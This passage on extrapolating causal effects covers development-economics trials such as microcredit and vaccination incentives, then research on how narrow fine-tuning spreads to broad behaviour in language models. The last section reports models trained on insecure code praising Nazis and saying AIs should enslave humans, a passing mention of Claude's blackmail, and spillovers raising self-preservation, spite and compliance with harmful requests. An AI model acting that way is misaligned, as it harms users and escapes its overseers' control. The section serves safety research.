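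Khosrowi's more specific objection, in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), is that the aflatoxin case was an attributive extrapolation, meaning that both the suspected cause and the effect had already occurred. When scientists compared the species, people had already been eating mouldy food, and those exposed had more liver cancer. Many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, so the question was whether aflatoxin was responsible for some of the cases. A ministry has to make a predictive extrapolation, about a programme that nobody in the new place has experienced.

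His example is the free distribution of bed nets to prevent malaria:

nets distributed → nets properly installed → fewer infections

In some places people have used the nets for fishing, so installation is the stage to compare. But where nobody has distributed nets, no household has installed any, and no survey of existing behaviour, however large, can show how many households would install if they were given them. The same problem applies to the vaccination programme. Surveys in Haryana could show that parents were dropping out, but not whether 90 rupees would stop them, because no one had yet offered them the money.

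Khosrowi's objection also applies to reweighting, which adjusts a trial's result for the new population's mix of people. Suppose that the effect of an extra year of school depends on how much private tuition pupils get:

effect = b + g × tuition

Here b is the effect without tuition, and g is how much each weekly hour of tuition adds to it. If b = 2 and g = 3 in the trial, where pupils have two hours a week, the effect is 8. Reweighting for a place where pupils have one hour gives 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. But Khosrowi imagines a place where classmates stigmatise pupils who need tuition, which could make g negative. If g is −1 there, the true effect is 2 − 1 = 1. Researchers could not learn this by counting tuition hours. To measure g directly, they would have to vary the amount of schooling in the new place, and that experiment would itself give them the effect they wanted to predict.

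Khosrowi recommends testing parts of the mechanism separately and asking people about the rest. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide without giving anyone a net, and villagers might readily say they would rather have a fishing net. He recognises that people may be overconfident about what they would do, or may give whichever answer they think will get them something free. Parents in Haryana, for example, would probably have said they'd come back for 90 rupees a visit. Khosrowi also expects such evidence to show at best the direction of an effect, and rarely its size.

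The circle is a serious problem for anyone who wants certainty, but less so for a ministry that wants to improve its odds of success. A pilot that pays parents in a few villages for three months is technically a study of the programme in the new place, so Khosrowi would say it falls into the circle. But it would cost far less than an 18-month trial, and planners could rely on the Udaipur results for what the pilot was too short to show, such as whether parents keep responding until the end of the vaccination course.

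Trott came to Steel's book from research on language models. A developer has one advantage over a ministry because she can simulate a situation for a model before it arises in deployment. Measurements inside the model might serve as Steel's intermediate stages.

### When a mechanism is evidence

Checking the steps of a mechanism is better at ruling a programme out than at showing that it will work. Suppose a programme needs four conditions, each with an independent 80 percent chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 41 percent. A survey that confirms one condition raises that chance to 51 percent, whereas a survey that refutes one reduces it to zero. In Rwanda, two weeks of questions refuted a condition, and that was enough to change the decision. In Haryana, the surveys confirmed the conditions they could check, but no survey could check the most important one, which was how parents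 would respond to the payment.

A proposed mechanism is also more useful if the original trial could have shown it to be wrong. If lentils had brought in more families for the early vaccinations in Udaipur, the explanation based on dropping out would have been wrong. The explanation for the Kenyan HIV programme's success had not been tested in this way, so the survey in Rwanda could show only that one plausible explanation did not apply there.

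Other explanations have not been tested. Food incentives in Timor-Leste did not lead more patients to complete tuberculosis treatment. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this might be because the treatment was daily, because the patients were adults, because most already complied, or because people regard treatment differently from prevention. As with the differences between the Polish and British microcredit schemes, no evidence shows which of these mattered.

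The villages where the package backfired present a similar difficulty. Economists have one well-supported mechanism by which small payments encourage people and another by which they discourage them, so together they could explain any result in Haryana. A real test would be to predict the immunisation rate above which the package should do harm in another state, and then try the package there.

Planners can sometimes extrapolate without knowing the mechanism. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that extrapolation does not always require evidence of mechanisms, and Haryana's policy gives their view some support. J-PAL recommends adding small, rising incentives only in areas of the state with particularly low immunisation. This recommendation rests on the measured pattern of effects, which holds whether or not anyone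 can explain it, and applies to villages much like those in the trial.

The pattern is a less reliable guide in a state where immunisation is low for another reason. Before the camps in Udaipur, nearly half the nurses were absent on any given day. A planner who knew only that incentives work best where immunisation is low would have chosen such a district first and paid parents to visit clinics that were often unstaffed.

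## Seven microcredit trials and the prediction for an eighth place

J-PAL's advice for Haryana relied on a pattern of effects that researchers had measured within one state. With trials of the same programme in several countries, they can also measure how much its effect varies from place to place, and use that to predict the effect somewhere new.

Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, used seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) to predict its effect in an eighth place. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for promoting such loans, hoped they would help poor people start or expand businesses. Critics feared they would leave borrowers with debts they couldn't repay. Meager's prediction is more modest than either. Access to microcredit has an even chance of raising the average household's business profit by between 0 and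 11 dollars a fortnight, and a one in four chance of lowering it.

### The seven trials

Each trial used a lottery to expand lending, but the loans and the borrowers differed a great deal:

| Country | How lending expanded | Yearly interest | Loan size, as a share of average national income | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | Loans to applicants the lender had narrowly rejected | 22% | 9% | 14 |
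| Ethiopia | New branches | 12% | 118% | 36 |
| India | New branches | 24% | 22% | 40 |
| Mexico | New branches and advertising | 100% | 6% | 16 |
| Mongolia | New branches, aimed at likely borrowers | 24% | 36% | 19 |
| Morocco | New branches | 13.5% | 21% | 24 |
| Philippines | Loans to borderline applicants | 63% | 24% | 36 |

All seven trials measured business profit, revenue and spending, and some also measured household consumption. Meager counted households without a business as having zero profit, so that average profit would rise if the loans led people to open profitable businesses.

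Meager estimated the effect of offering credit. Dividing that effect by the take-up rate, as Angrist and Meager did for targeted instruction, would be risky because a borrower may lend some of the money to a neighbour who took no loan.

### Separating chance from real differences

The seven estimates would differ by chance even if microcredit had exactly the same effect everywhere. A hierarchical model separates this chance variation from real differences between places. It rests on two assumptions:

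1. Each place k has its own true effect, τ(k), and the trial there gives an estimate that is off by chance: estimate(k) ~ N(τ(k), se(k)²)
2. The true effects vary around a general average, τ: τ(k) ~ N(τ, σ²)

N(m, v) is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and variance v, the square of the standard deviation. The trial's standard error is se(k), and σ measures how far the true effects typically lie from their average.

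Suppose five equally large trials find effects of −8, 2, 7, 12 and 22, each with a standard error of 10. The average is 7 and the variance of the five estimates is 125. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 10² = 100. The remaining 25 comes from real differences between places, so σ is about 5.

The model then revises the estimate for each place. The place where the trial found 22 may well have an above-average effect, but chance probably raised the result too. Since chance accounts for 100/125, or 80 percent, of the variation, the best estimate is 80 percent of the way from 22 to the average of 7: 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.

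The best prediction for a sixth place is 7. The average of the five trials may differ from the true average across places, which contributes a variance of 125/5 = 25, and the sixth place may differ from that true average, which contributes σ² = 25. The total variance is 50, a standard deviation of about 7, so the 95 percent range runs from −7 to 21. With a hundred such trials, researchers would know that the true average lay between about 5 and 9, but the range for the next place would still run from −3 to 17, because more trials don't reduce the differences between places.

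The calculation above treats σ as known, but five trials give only a rough estimate of it. Meager's Bayesian method starts from broad assumptions and allows for every plausible value of σ, which widens the ranges. With only seven trials, those starting assumptions have some influence on the results. The usual alternative, a simple pooled average, assumes that σ is zero instead of estimating it.

### What the pooled data show

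For business profit, in dollars per fortnight adjusted for local prices, the results were:

| | Best estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, simple pooling | 7.3 | −1.8 to 16.3 |
| Average effect, hierarchical model | 6.8 | −3.0 to 24.5 |
| Effect in an eighth place, hierarchical model | about 7 | −16 to 40 |

The last range comes from *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2016), an earlier version of the study. Households in the comparison groups made about 95 dollars a fortnight, so an extra 7 dollars would not transform their lives. The simple pooled range describes only the average, so using it to forecast the result in an eighth place would be far too confident.

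Simple pooling also showed a statistically significant rise in business revenue and fall in spending on "temptation" goods such as cigarettes. Neither effect was clearly different from zero in the hierarchical model. The most precise trials had mostly found effects close to zero, and the model pulled the noisier estimates towards theirs.

Meager's main figure, that chance explains about 60 percent of the variation between the estimates, is an average of three different measures. On the measure that directly separates chance from real differences, chance explains only about 40 percent of the variation across the six outcomes, and 50 percent for profit, so the real differences were substantial. But the places themselves were very different, with average profits and spending in the comparison groups varying by much more than chance could explain. This makes the similarity of the effects more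 impressive.

Much of the real variation came from the 27 percent of households that already had a business. For the others, the effect on profit was almost exactly zero in every place. Business owners gained more on average, but the estimated difference ranged from −22 to 68 dollars across places, and each estimate was very uncertain. In the India trial, business owners had a large, significant gain, and a lender who relied on that trial alone would have expected the same elsewhere. An existing business looks like a support factor for microcredit, but there are evidently others.

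In VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019), Meager concludes that the worst fears about external validity "seem unfounded in this case". That seems right if the fear was that we can learn nothing from trials in other countries. The seven trials make it very unlikely that microcredit would double profits in an eighth place, though they don't settle whether it would raise profits at all.

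### Which places the prediction covers

The prediction assumes that the eighth place is exchangeable with the other seven, meaning that before seeing any results, a forecaster would have had no basis for ranking the places by their effects. Formally, swapping the places' labels would leave the joint probability distribution of their effects unchanged. The places can still differ, and the forecaster may even think of reasons why the effect would be larger in one of them, as long as she doesn't know how all the reasons add up.

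If an official in the invented example knows that the sixth place lacks something the programme needs, then 7 is the wrong starting point and the range of −7 to 21 is wrong too. Kenya's education ministry was in this position if it had reason to think that its payroll and inspectors were worse than a charity's. Anyone who predicts a training method's effect on an eighth language model from its effects on seven others also assumes that there is no known reason to expect a different effect on the eighth.

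Meager limits the prediction to places where researchers could plausibly have run a trial, and leaves policymakers to judge whether theirs is one. The prediction may apply even more narrowly. Morduch (2020), in *Why RCTs failed to answer the biggest questions about microcredit impact*, points out that the trials deliberately studied marginal customers and locations, such as applicants in Bosnia whom the lender had narrowly rejected. Morduch quotes an argument that such trials probably understate the average benefit of microcredit, though nobody can say by how much. The trials are good evidence for a lender considering a small expansion, but weaker evidence about what microcredit does for its keenest customers or would do in a country that had none.

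If the forecaster knows how the new place differs, she can in principle build the difference into the model. For interest rates, the second assumption would become

τ(k) ~ N(τ + β × interest(k), σ²)

where β is the change in the effect for each extra point of interest. The places then need to be exchangeable only after allowing for their interest rates. But Meager had eight such features to consider and seven trials, and with that many features some formula will always fit seven results perfectly. Meager therefore used a method that holds every β close to zero unless the data strongly favour a larger value, and drew conclusions only about which features predicted best. Interest rates, loan size and whether the lender targeted women did better than the way researchers had run the lottery. Cheaper and smaller loans went with better results. That is a reasonable hint for the next trial, but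 an official could not use it to work out how much to add to 7 dollars for a low interest rate.

### A biased estimate from the right place

An official may also have local evidence that is not from a trial. If some households in the eighth place already borrow, she can compare their profits with those of similar households that don't, although borrowers may be more enterprising to begin with. Pritchett found that biased local figures for private schools were more accurate than a rigorous estimate from elsewhere, extending a comparison in *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013).

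They judged estimates by their expected squared error. For the local estimate, this is

bias² + its sampling variance

where the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. An estimate from elsewhere has no bias of this kind, but the true effect there may be different. For the average of n equally large trials in exchangeable places, the expected squared error is

σ² + (σ² + se²)/n

The first σ² is there because the official's own place may be unusual. The σ² inside the brackets is there because the places with trials may be unusual too, and it matters less as trials accumulate. (Pritchett and Sandefur's own formula leaves out this second part, which makes a single distant trial look somewhat better than it is.)

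With the figures from the invented example, σ = 5 and se = 10, and a local survey with a standard error of 3, the errors are:

| Source of the prediction | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One trial elsewhere | 150 | 12.2 |
| Five trials elsewhere | 50 | 7.1 |
| A hundred trials elsewhere | 26 | 5.1 |
| Local survey with a bias of 3 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Local survey with a bias of 5 | 34 | 5.8 |
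| Local survey with a bias of 10 | 109 | 10.4 |

The survey with a bias of 10 has a smaller error than a single distant trial but a larger error than five. The survey with a bias of 3 has a smaller error than any number of distant trials, because their error cannot fall below σ² = 25. Similarly, Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, found that local non-experimental evidence on microcredit, migration and education had a smaller error than trials from elsewhere, and that adding more of those trials reduced this advantage but did not necessarily reverse it.

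Their class-size example shows how large the gap can be. In Indian primary schools, a simple comparison suggested that ten more pupils in a class raised test scores by 0.027 SD. An experiment in the same schools found an increase of 0.064 SD, so the comparison was off by 0.037, a squared error of 0.0014. A trial in Tennessee had found that ten more pupils lowered scores by 0.27 SD. Applied to India, that result is off by 0.334, a squared error of 0.112, which is 80 times as large.

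The example is weaker than the factor of 80 makes it look. The Indian experiment's estimate was not statistically different from zero. The experiment also made classes smaller by sending the weakest pupils to a remedial teacher for part of the day, which Tennessee did not do, so some of the difference may come from the programme rather than the country. Pritchett and Sandefur call their calculations illustrative because so few places have both kinds of estimate.

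Meager objects that they analysed each microcredit trial separately and so counted chance differences between the estimates as real ones. In the invented example, someone making this mistake would take the whole variance of 125 for σ², calculate the squared error of five trials as 150 instead of 50, and wrongly prefer the survey with a bias of 10.

The official's main difficulty is that she doesn't know the bias. Pritchett and Sandefur could measure it in India only because somebody had run an experiment there. As with Khosrowi's bed nets, there is nothing to survey where nobody has yet offered microcredit.

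When she has both kinds of evidence, she can combine them. Suppose she thinks the survey's bias is typically about 5 but could go in either direction. Giving the survey 60 percent of the weight and the five trials 40 percent reduces the expected squared error to about 20, compared with 34 for the survey alone and 50 for the trials alone.

### Twenty kinds of programme

Microcredit might be much more or less predictable than other development programmes. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) collected results for many kinds of programme and found that effects varied a great deal between studies of the same kind of programme. Government programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after allowing for study size. This fits what happened to Kenya's contract teachers.

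In slides on an earlier version of the work, Vivalt reports on 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, with 474 of the evaluations randomised. A prediction that ignored the characteristics of the study and the programme got the sign of another study's effect right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Its typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. Chance accounted for only 9 percent of the variation.

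That last figure is hard to compare with Meager's 60 percent, although the two seem to conflict. Vivalt's categories are broad, so programmes in the same category may differ in what they provide as well as in where they run. The share also depends on how precise the studies are. If the standard error of the trials in the invented example were 2 instead of 10, chance would account for 4/(25 + 4), or 14 percent, of the variation, even though the places would differ no more than before.

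Meager's ranges for the eighth place imply a typical error of roughly 8 to 14 dollars, or between one and two times the average effect. They also imply a 75 percent chance that the effect on profit is positive. So what Meager calls moderate variation and what Vivalt calls large variation leave a policymaker with fairly similar uncertainty.

Vivalt has since argued for reporting the variance of the true effects (σ² here) instead of a measure that mixes it with chance. Vivalt also found that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. Rachel Glennerster, who recommends reasoning from mechanisms, thinks generalisability is much less of a problem and is not convinced by how Vivalt measured it, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*. They may disagree partly about what ought to transfer,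 since Glennerster does not count a failure of local delivery against a result.

### Replication as a test of transfer

Defenders of trials have a good reply to much of this. The research centre IGC says that external validity becomes an empirical question when there are enough replications. Researchers can set aside the result from one place, predict it from the others and check how far off the prediction is. World Bank staff have started a partnership with the World Food Programme to run similar experiments in several countries for this purpose.

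The most thorough test used a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people into groups as a lottery would. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, so researchers can compare them with parents of a boy and a girl to estimate how the children's sex affects family size and mothers' employment. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018) repeated this comparison more than 100 times with census data from around the world, going back to 1960. The "treatment" and the outcomes were the same every time, so differences in programme design could not explain the variation in results.

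They predicted the effect in each country and year from the others, and measured how the error depended on the differences between them. Differences between countries, such as how many people work, mattered more than differences between individual mothers. A mother's characteristics also had different implications in different countries, so a 35-year-old in a poor country might respond differently from one in a rich country. Reweighting cannot correct for this. But the censuses recorded only a few facts about each mother, and some of the country-level measures were closely related to the outcomes, so the relative importance of country and individual differences could be different for other programmes.

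Replications are a fair test only if the places that have had trials resemble those that have not. Hunt Allcott (2015) found that this condition failed in the United States, where the company Opower ran 111 randomised trials of a programme that sent households reports on their energy use to encourage them to save. Predictions based on the first ten trials, with detailed data on the households, substantially overstated the savings in the next 101. One reason was that energy suppliers in environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more. Researchers could not have learned from the first ten results that the early sites were not exchangeable with the later ones.

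A trial's results can also depend on the year in which it takes place. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, followed the same populations over time and found that the returns to investment in farming in India and Ghana, small businesses in Sri Lanka and schooling in Indonesia changed significantly from one period to another. The returns depended on shocks that affect everyone at once, such as rainfall and changes in prices.

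Suppose a trial finds a 20 percent return on fertiliser with a standard error of 2 points, and the true return varies between years with a standard deviation of 8. The trial's own 95 percent range is 16 to 24. For a future year, the variance is 8² for the trial year, 8² for the future year and 2² for sampling error, or 132 in all, so the range becomes −3 to 43. Adding more farmers to the trial would hardly narrow this range, because they would all have the same weather. An earlier version of *External Validity in a Stochastic World* shows how to widen the reported range in this way, using estimates of how often such shocks occur.

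If each trial is run in only one period, a hierarchical model cannot separate differences due to place from differences due to time. Udry (2024) describes two ways to cope with so much variation. Researchers can run more trials and pool the results, or model why the effects differ.

### Choosing where to run the next trial

Some economists now combine the two, using a model to decide where a trial would be most informative. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a programme that helps migrant workers send money home by mobile phone. In a trial on one migration route in Bangladesh, the programme had increased the amount sent and reduced rural poverty. The question was whether to offer it on each of hundreds of other routes in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, with a budget for only a few more trials.

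They began by making a forecast for every route, based partly on an economic model of migrants' decisions, fitted to data from the first trial, and partly on the assumption that similar routes have similar effects. For each possible set of trial sites, they then calculated how much they could expect the results to improve later decisions about all the routes. The best sites were fairly typical ones where it was uncertain whether the programme would be worthwhile. A trial on a route where success is almost certain is unlikely to change anyone's mind, much as another success in a standard level of the coin game did not change the odds.

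Charities often start where a programme is most likely to succeed. Gechter and colleagues calculated that running trials on the routes with the highest expected effects, and assuming the same results elsewhere, could do more harm than running no further trials. Choosing a single route at random brought almost no benefit. But the calculation for random sites also used the results more crudely, with the planner offering the programme either everywhere or nowhere, so the choice of site was not the only reason for the poor outcome.

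These gains are also predictions from the model that chose the sites, and nobody has yet compared them with results on the other routes. The economists combined their account of migrants' decisions with the simpler assumption about similar routes because that account might be wrong. Neither part of the forecast would account for a cause that nobody had measured, such as customers' concern for the environment in the early Opower sites.

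## Narrow training with broad effects in language models

Developers often train a finished language model further for one task and want to know what else that training will change. In 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. The resulting model also praised Nazi ideology, gave violent advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, although the examples used in this extra training contained only code. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

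The broad effects of narrow training surprised even the researchers who found them, and other researchers have since looked for ways to predict such side effects. Some look for a mechanism inside the model. Others use results from several models to forecast the result in another, roughly as Meager did with microcredit.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. The trained model wrote insecure code in over 80 percent of new tasks. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the later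 GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect, and Betley's team suspects that the intent implied by the examples matters. Like the nutrition advice in Tamil Nadu, the original examples fit two descriptions, "write insecure code" and "harm the user without saying so". When the user asks for insecure code, the examples fit only the first.

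Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the harm is diffuse and serves no apparent goal. Another difference is that the coin agents were rewarded for something their designers wanted, whereas the training examples here were bad from the start, and the surprise was how far the bad behavior spread.

The 20 percent figure depends a good deal on the questions. The team had picked those eight because the answers were interesting. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate.

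Other details can mislead researchers about how long the effect lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately and permanently, but most of this result came from a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

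A single overall rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show which kinds a model has picked up. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had increased. A useful forecast would therefore have to cover which behaviours will change, as well as how much misbehaviour to expect.

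### The toxic persona

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting it, and see how the model's answers change.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for directions in GPT-4o's activations that could explain the spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and, ideally, a recognisable meaning. Of the 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most.

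The strongest of the ten features was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that further training on bad advice makes it more like the characters who give such advice, including in their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for the text most closely associated with them. The search turned up stories of villains and domination, which fits the explanation that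 Kutasov's team gave for Claude's blackmail.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads in each copy by how strongly they pushed the model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39 to 23 percent in the medical copy, from 51 to 13 percent in the financial one and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports one. This is decent evidence of a shared mechanism, though it comes from nine test questions and one model.

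Wang's most useful result for forecasting came from training models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, while behavioural tests showed no misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code, so the feature gave an earlier warning than the tests.

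However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they repeated the first step of the search without the misbehaviour tests, the feature was still among the 100 that had risen most. A developer who suspected nothing would still have to identify it as important from that list, and Wang and colleagues say they do not know how well that step would go.

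### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of personas makes the effect sound stranger than it is. In their account, harmful training changes a model's response to a prompt more when the prompt is closer to the training data in the model's internal representations.

They tested this with 12 combinations of open models and narrow, harmful datasets. For each of 822 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots, they measured how far the model's activations were from their average on the training prompts. They took this measurement before the harmful training. Then they trained the models and had another model grade how evil the answers were. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated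 and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

The account also explains why format matters. When the researchers rewrote bad advice as code without changing its content, it caused only about half as much misalignment. Most of the test questions look like requests for advice, so training examples written as code resemble them less.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how well the trained models behaved, using activations from before the harmful training.

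The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the grades. It comes from the best-performing layer of each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The researchers also averaged the grades over groups of up to 20 prompts, and the grade for a single prompt would be harder to predict. When they paraphrased the eight original questions, distance was almost no help in predicting which versions would get the worst answers.

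Li's team offers two arguments against the persona explanation. One is based on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4 percent of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced that rate to 1 percent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15 percent. If all such models shared a single evil direction, removing the copy's direction should also have lowered the rate.

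The other argument is that a model merely instructed to be evil does not become less evil as prompts get further from the training data. This was true on average across four models, but in Olmo the correlation was −0.66 for the instructed model and −0.65 for the trained one, which weakens the argument. The two accounts may also be compatible, since training could make a bad character more likely to appear, especially in situations that resemble the training.

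### Reading activations without running the experiment

If activations reveal why a model does something, they should help an observer predict what it will do when the situation changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE, in which an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers, mostly to real users' requests. The investigator then makes different edits to the request and measures whether the behaviour changes.

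For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a program with a function that produced random numbers, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, half of them true, of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Claude Opus 4.8 judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or also with access to one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when the researchers studied a second model and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

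The tools' descriptions nearly always included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the conversation. The descriptions lacked the link between the two. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal relation for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

This doesn't contradict the work on personas. Wang's team compared a model before and after a short course of narrow training, which changes the model conspicuously, and the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies where researchers used such training to plant a quirk. The behaviours in CHIVE arose naturally, and ordinary features of the request caused them. Most were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools might do better on something like deliberate deception. In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless advise treating causal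 claims based on such tools only as "suggestive evidence".

CHIVE's tools could read Gemma's activations but could not change them or the request, because changing either would have come close to running the experiment. This is another instance of the extrapolator's circle, where the surest way to justify a prediction is to find out the answer. The tools avoided this problem, but they did not help.

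The similarity account does better, because a developer can measure distances before any harmful training and use them to get some indication of which prompts to worry about. But she needs already-trained models to learn which layer to use and whether a dataset does any harm at all.

She can use the persona feature only after training the model, but she doesn't have to catch the model misbehaving. The feature serves as an intermediate stage, like the DNA damage in Steel's aflatoxin example. A rise in the toxic persona feature is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a rise is not much reassurance, because the Olmo experiment suggests that not all misbehaviour passes through this stage.

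### Twenty-four traits, four methods, three models

The alternative is to collect results without trying to explain the mechanisms. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 propensities, or behavioural tendencies. Some were plainly undesirable, such as spitefulness and power-seeking, and others seemed harmless, such as cooperation and an interest in beauty. They pushed models towards one propensity at a time and measured how the other 23 changed.

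They did this in four ways:

- **System prompt.** Instructions placed before the conversation told the model to show the trait.
- **Examples in the prompt.** The model saw eight answers that showed the trait.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trained on 50 such answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the score was the reward.

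The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before it was trained as an assistant, and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. The base model cannot follow a system prompt, and the researchers did not try examples in the prompt with Nemotron, which left 240 runs. They excluded 24 of these in which the intended trait hardly changed.

Spillover is the change in trait B when researchers push a model towards trait A:

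spillover from A to B = (level of B afterwards − level of B before) / σ(B)

The judge gives each answer a score s from 0 to 100. The level of B is the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over the test questions for B, where q = (s + 0.5) / 101. Dividing by σ(B), the usual spread of these values, puts the traits on the same scale.

The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. Raising the score from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to the level, whereas raising it from 10 to 20 adds 0.79. This suits harmful traits, because a model that goes from almost never seeking power to sometimes seeking it has changed in an important way.

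Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait. The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
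| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Claude could read the test questions and the judge's instructions but none of the results. The researchers gave it various theories to work from, including a persona theory, but none worked clearly better than letting it use its own judgement. They think the persona theory is roughly right but incomplete, partly because it does not explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait have such different side effects.

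The third row of the table is a problem for any theory about particular traits, because a forecaster who predicted the same side effects whichever trait was being trained would do as well as one who used a system prompt. Hunter and colleagues call these common side effects drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed strongly towards the base model, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of the model's training as an assistant. Different models may also agree partly because they have some drift in common. Subtracting each model's drift before comparing them would show how far they agree about particular traits.

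The models also trained on the same 50 answers for each trait, and those answers inevitably contained hints of other traits. The correlation of 0.71 therefore applies when a developer reuses the same data. Another laboratory that wrote its own examples of cooperation might get different side effects, just as the two laboratories' documents about good AIs produced different results.

### When a harmless trait raises a harmful one

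Some of the side effects would worry a developer who thought she was making a harmless change. These are averages over the three models, and each effect was positive in all of them:

| Trait in the training data | Trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
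| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training on cooperation had the most surprising effects. In people, cooperation is associated with kindness, but the models trained on it became less agreeable and showed less concern for the user. If they had learned to go along with any request, that would explain why they complied with harmful ones, but not why they were punitive.

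Drift probably accounts for part of this. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, so much of the rise after training on cooperation might have occurred after training on almost anything. These are also the largest effects among several hundred pairs of traits, each based on one training run per model. Some would probably shrink if the training were repeated, as the estimated effect of the best of the 75 packages in Haryana did after correction. Agreement across three models makes it unlikely that they are all flukes.

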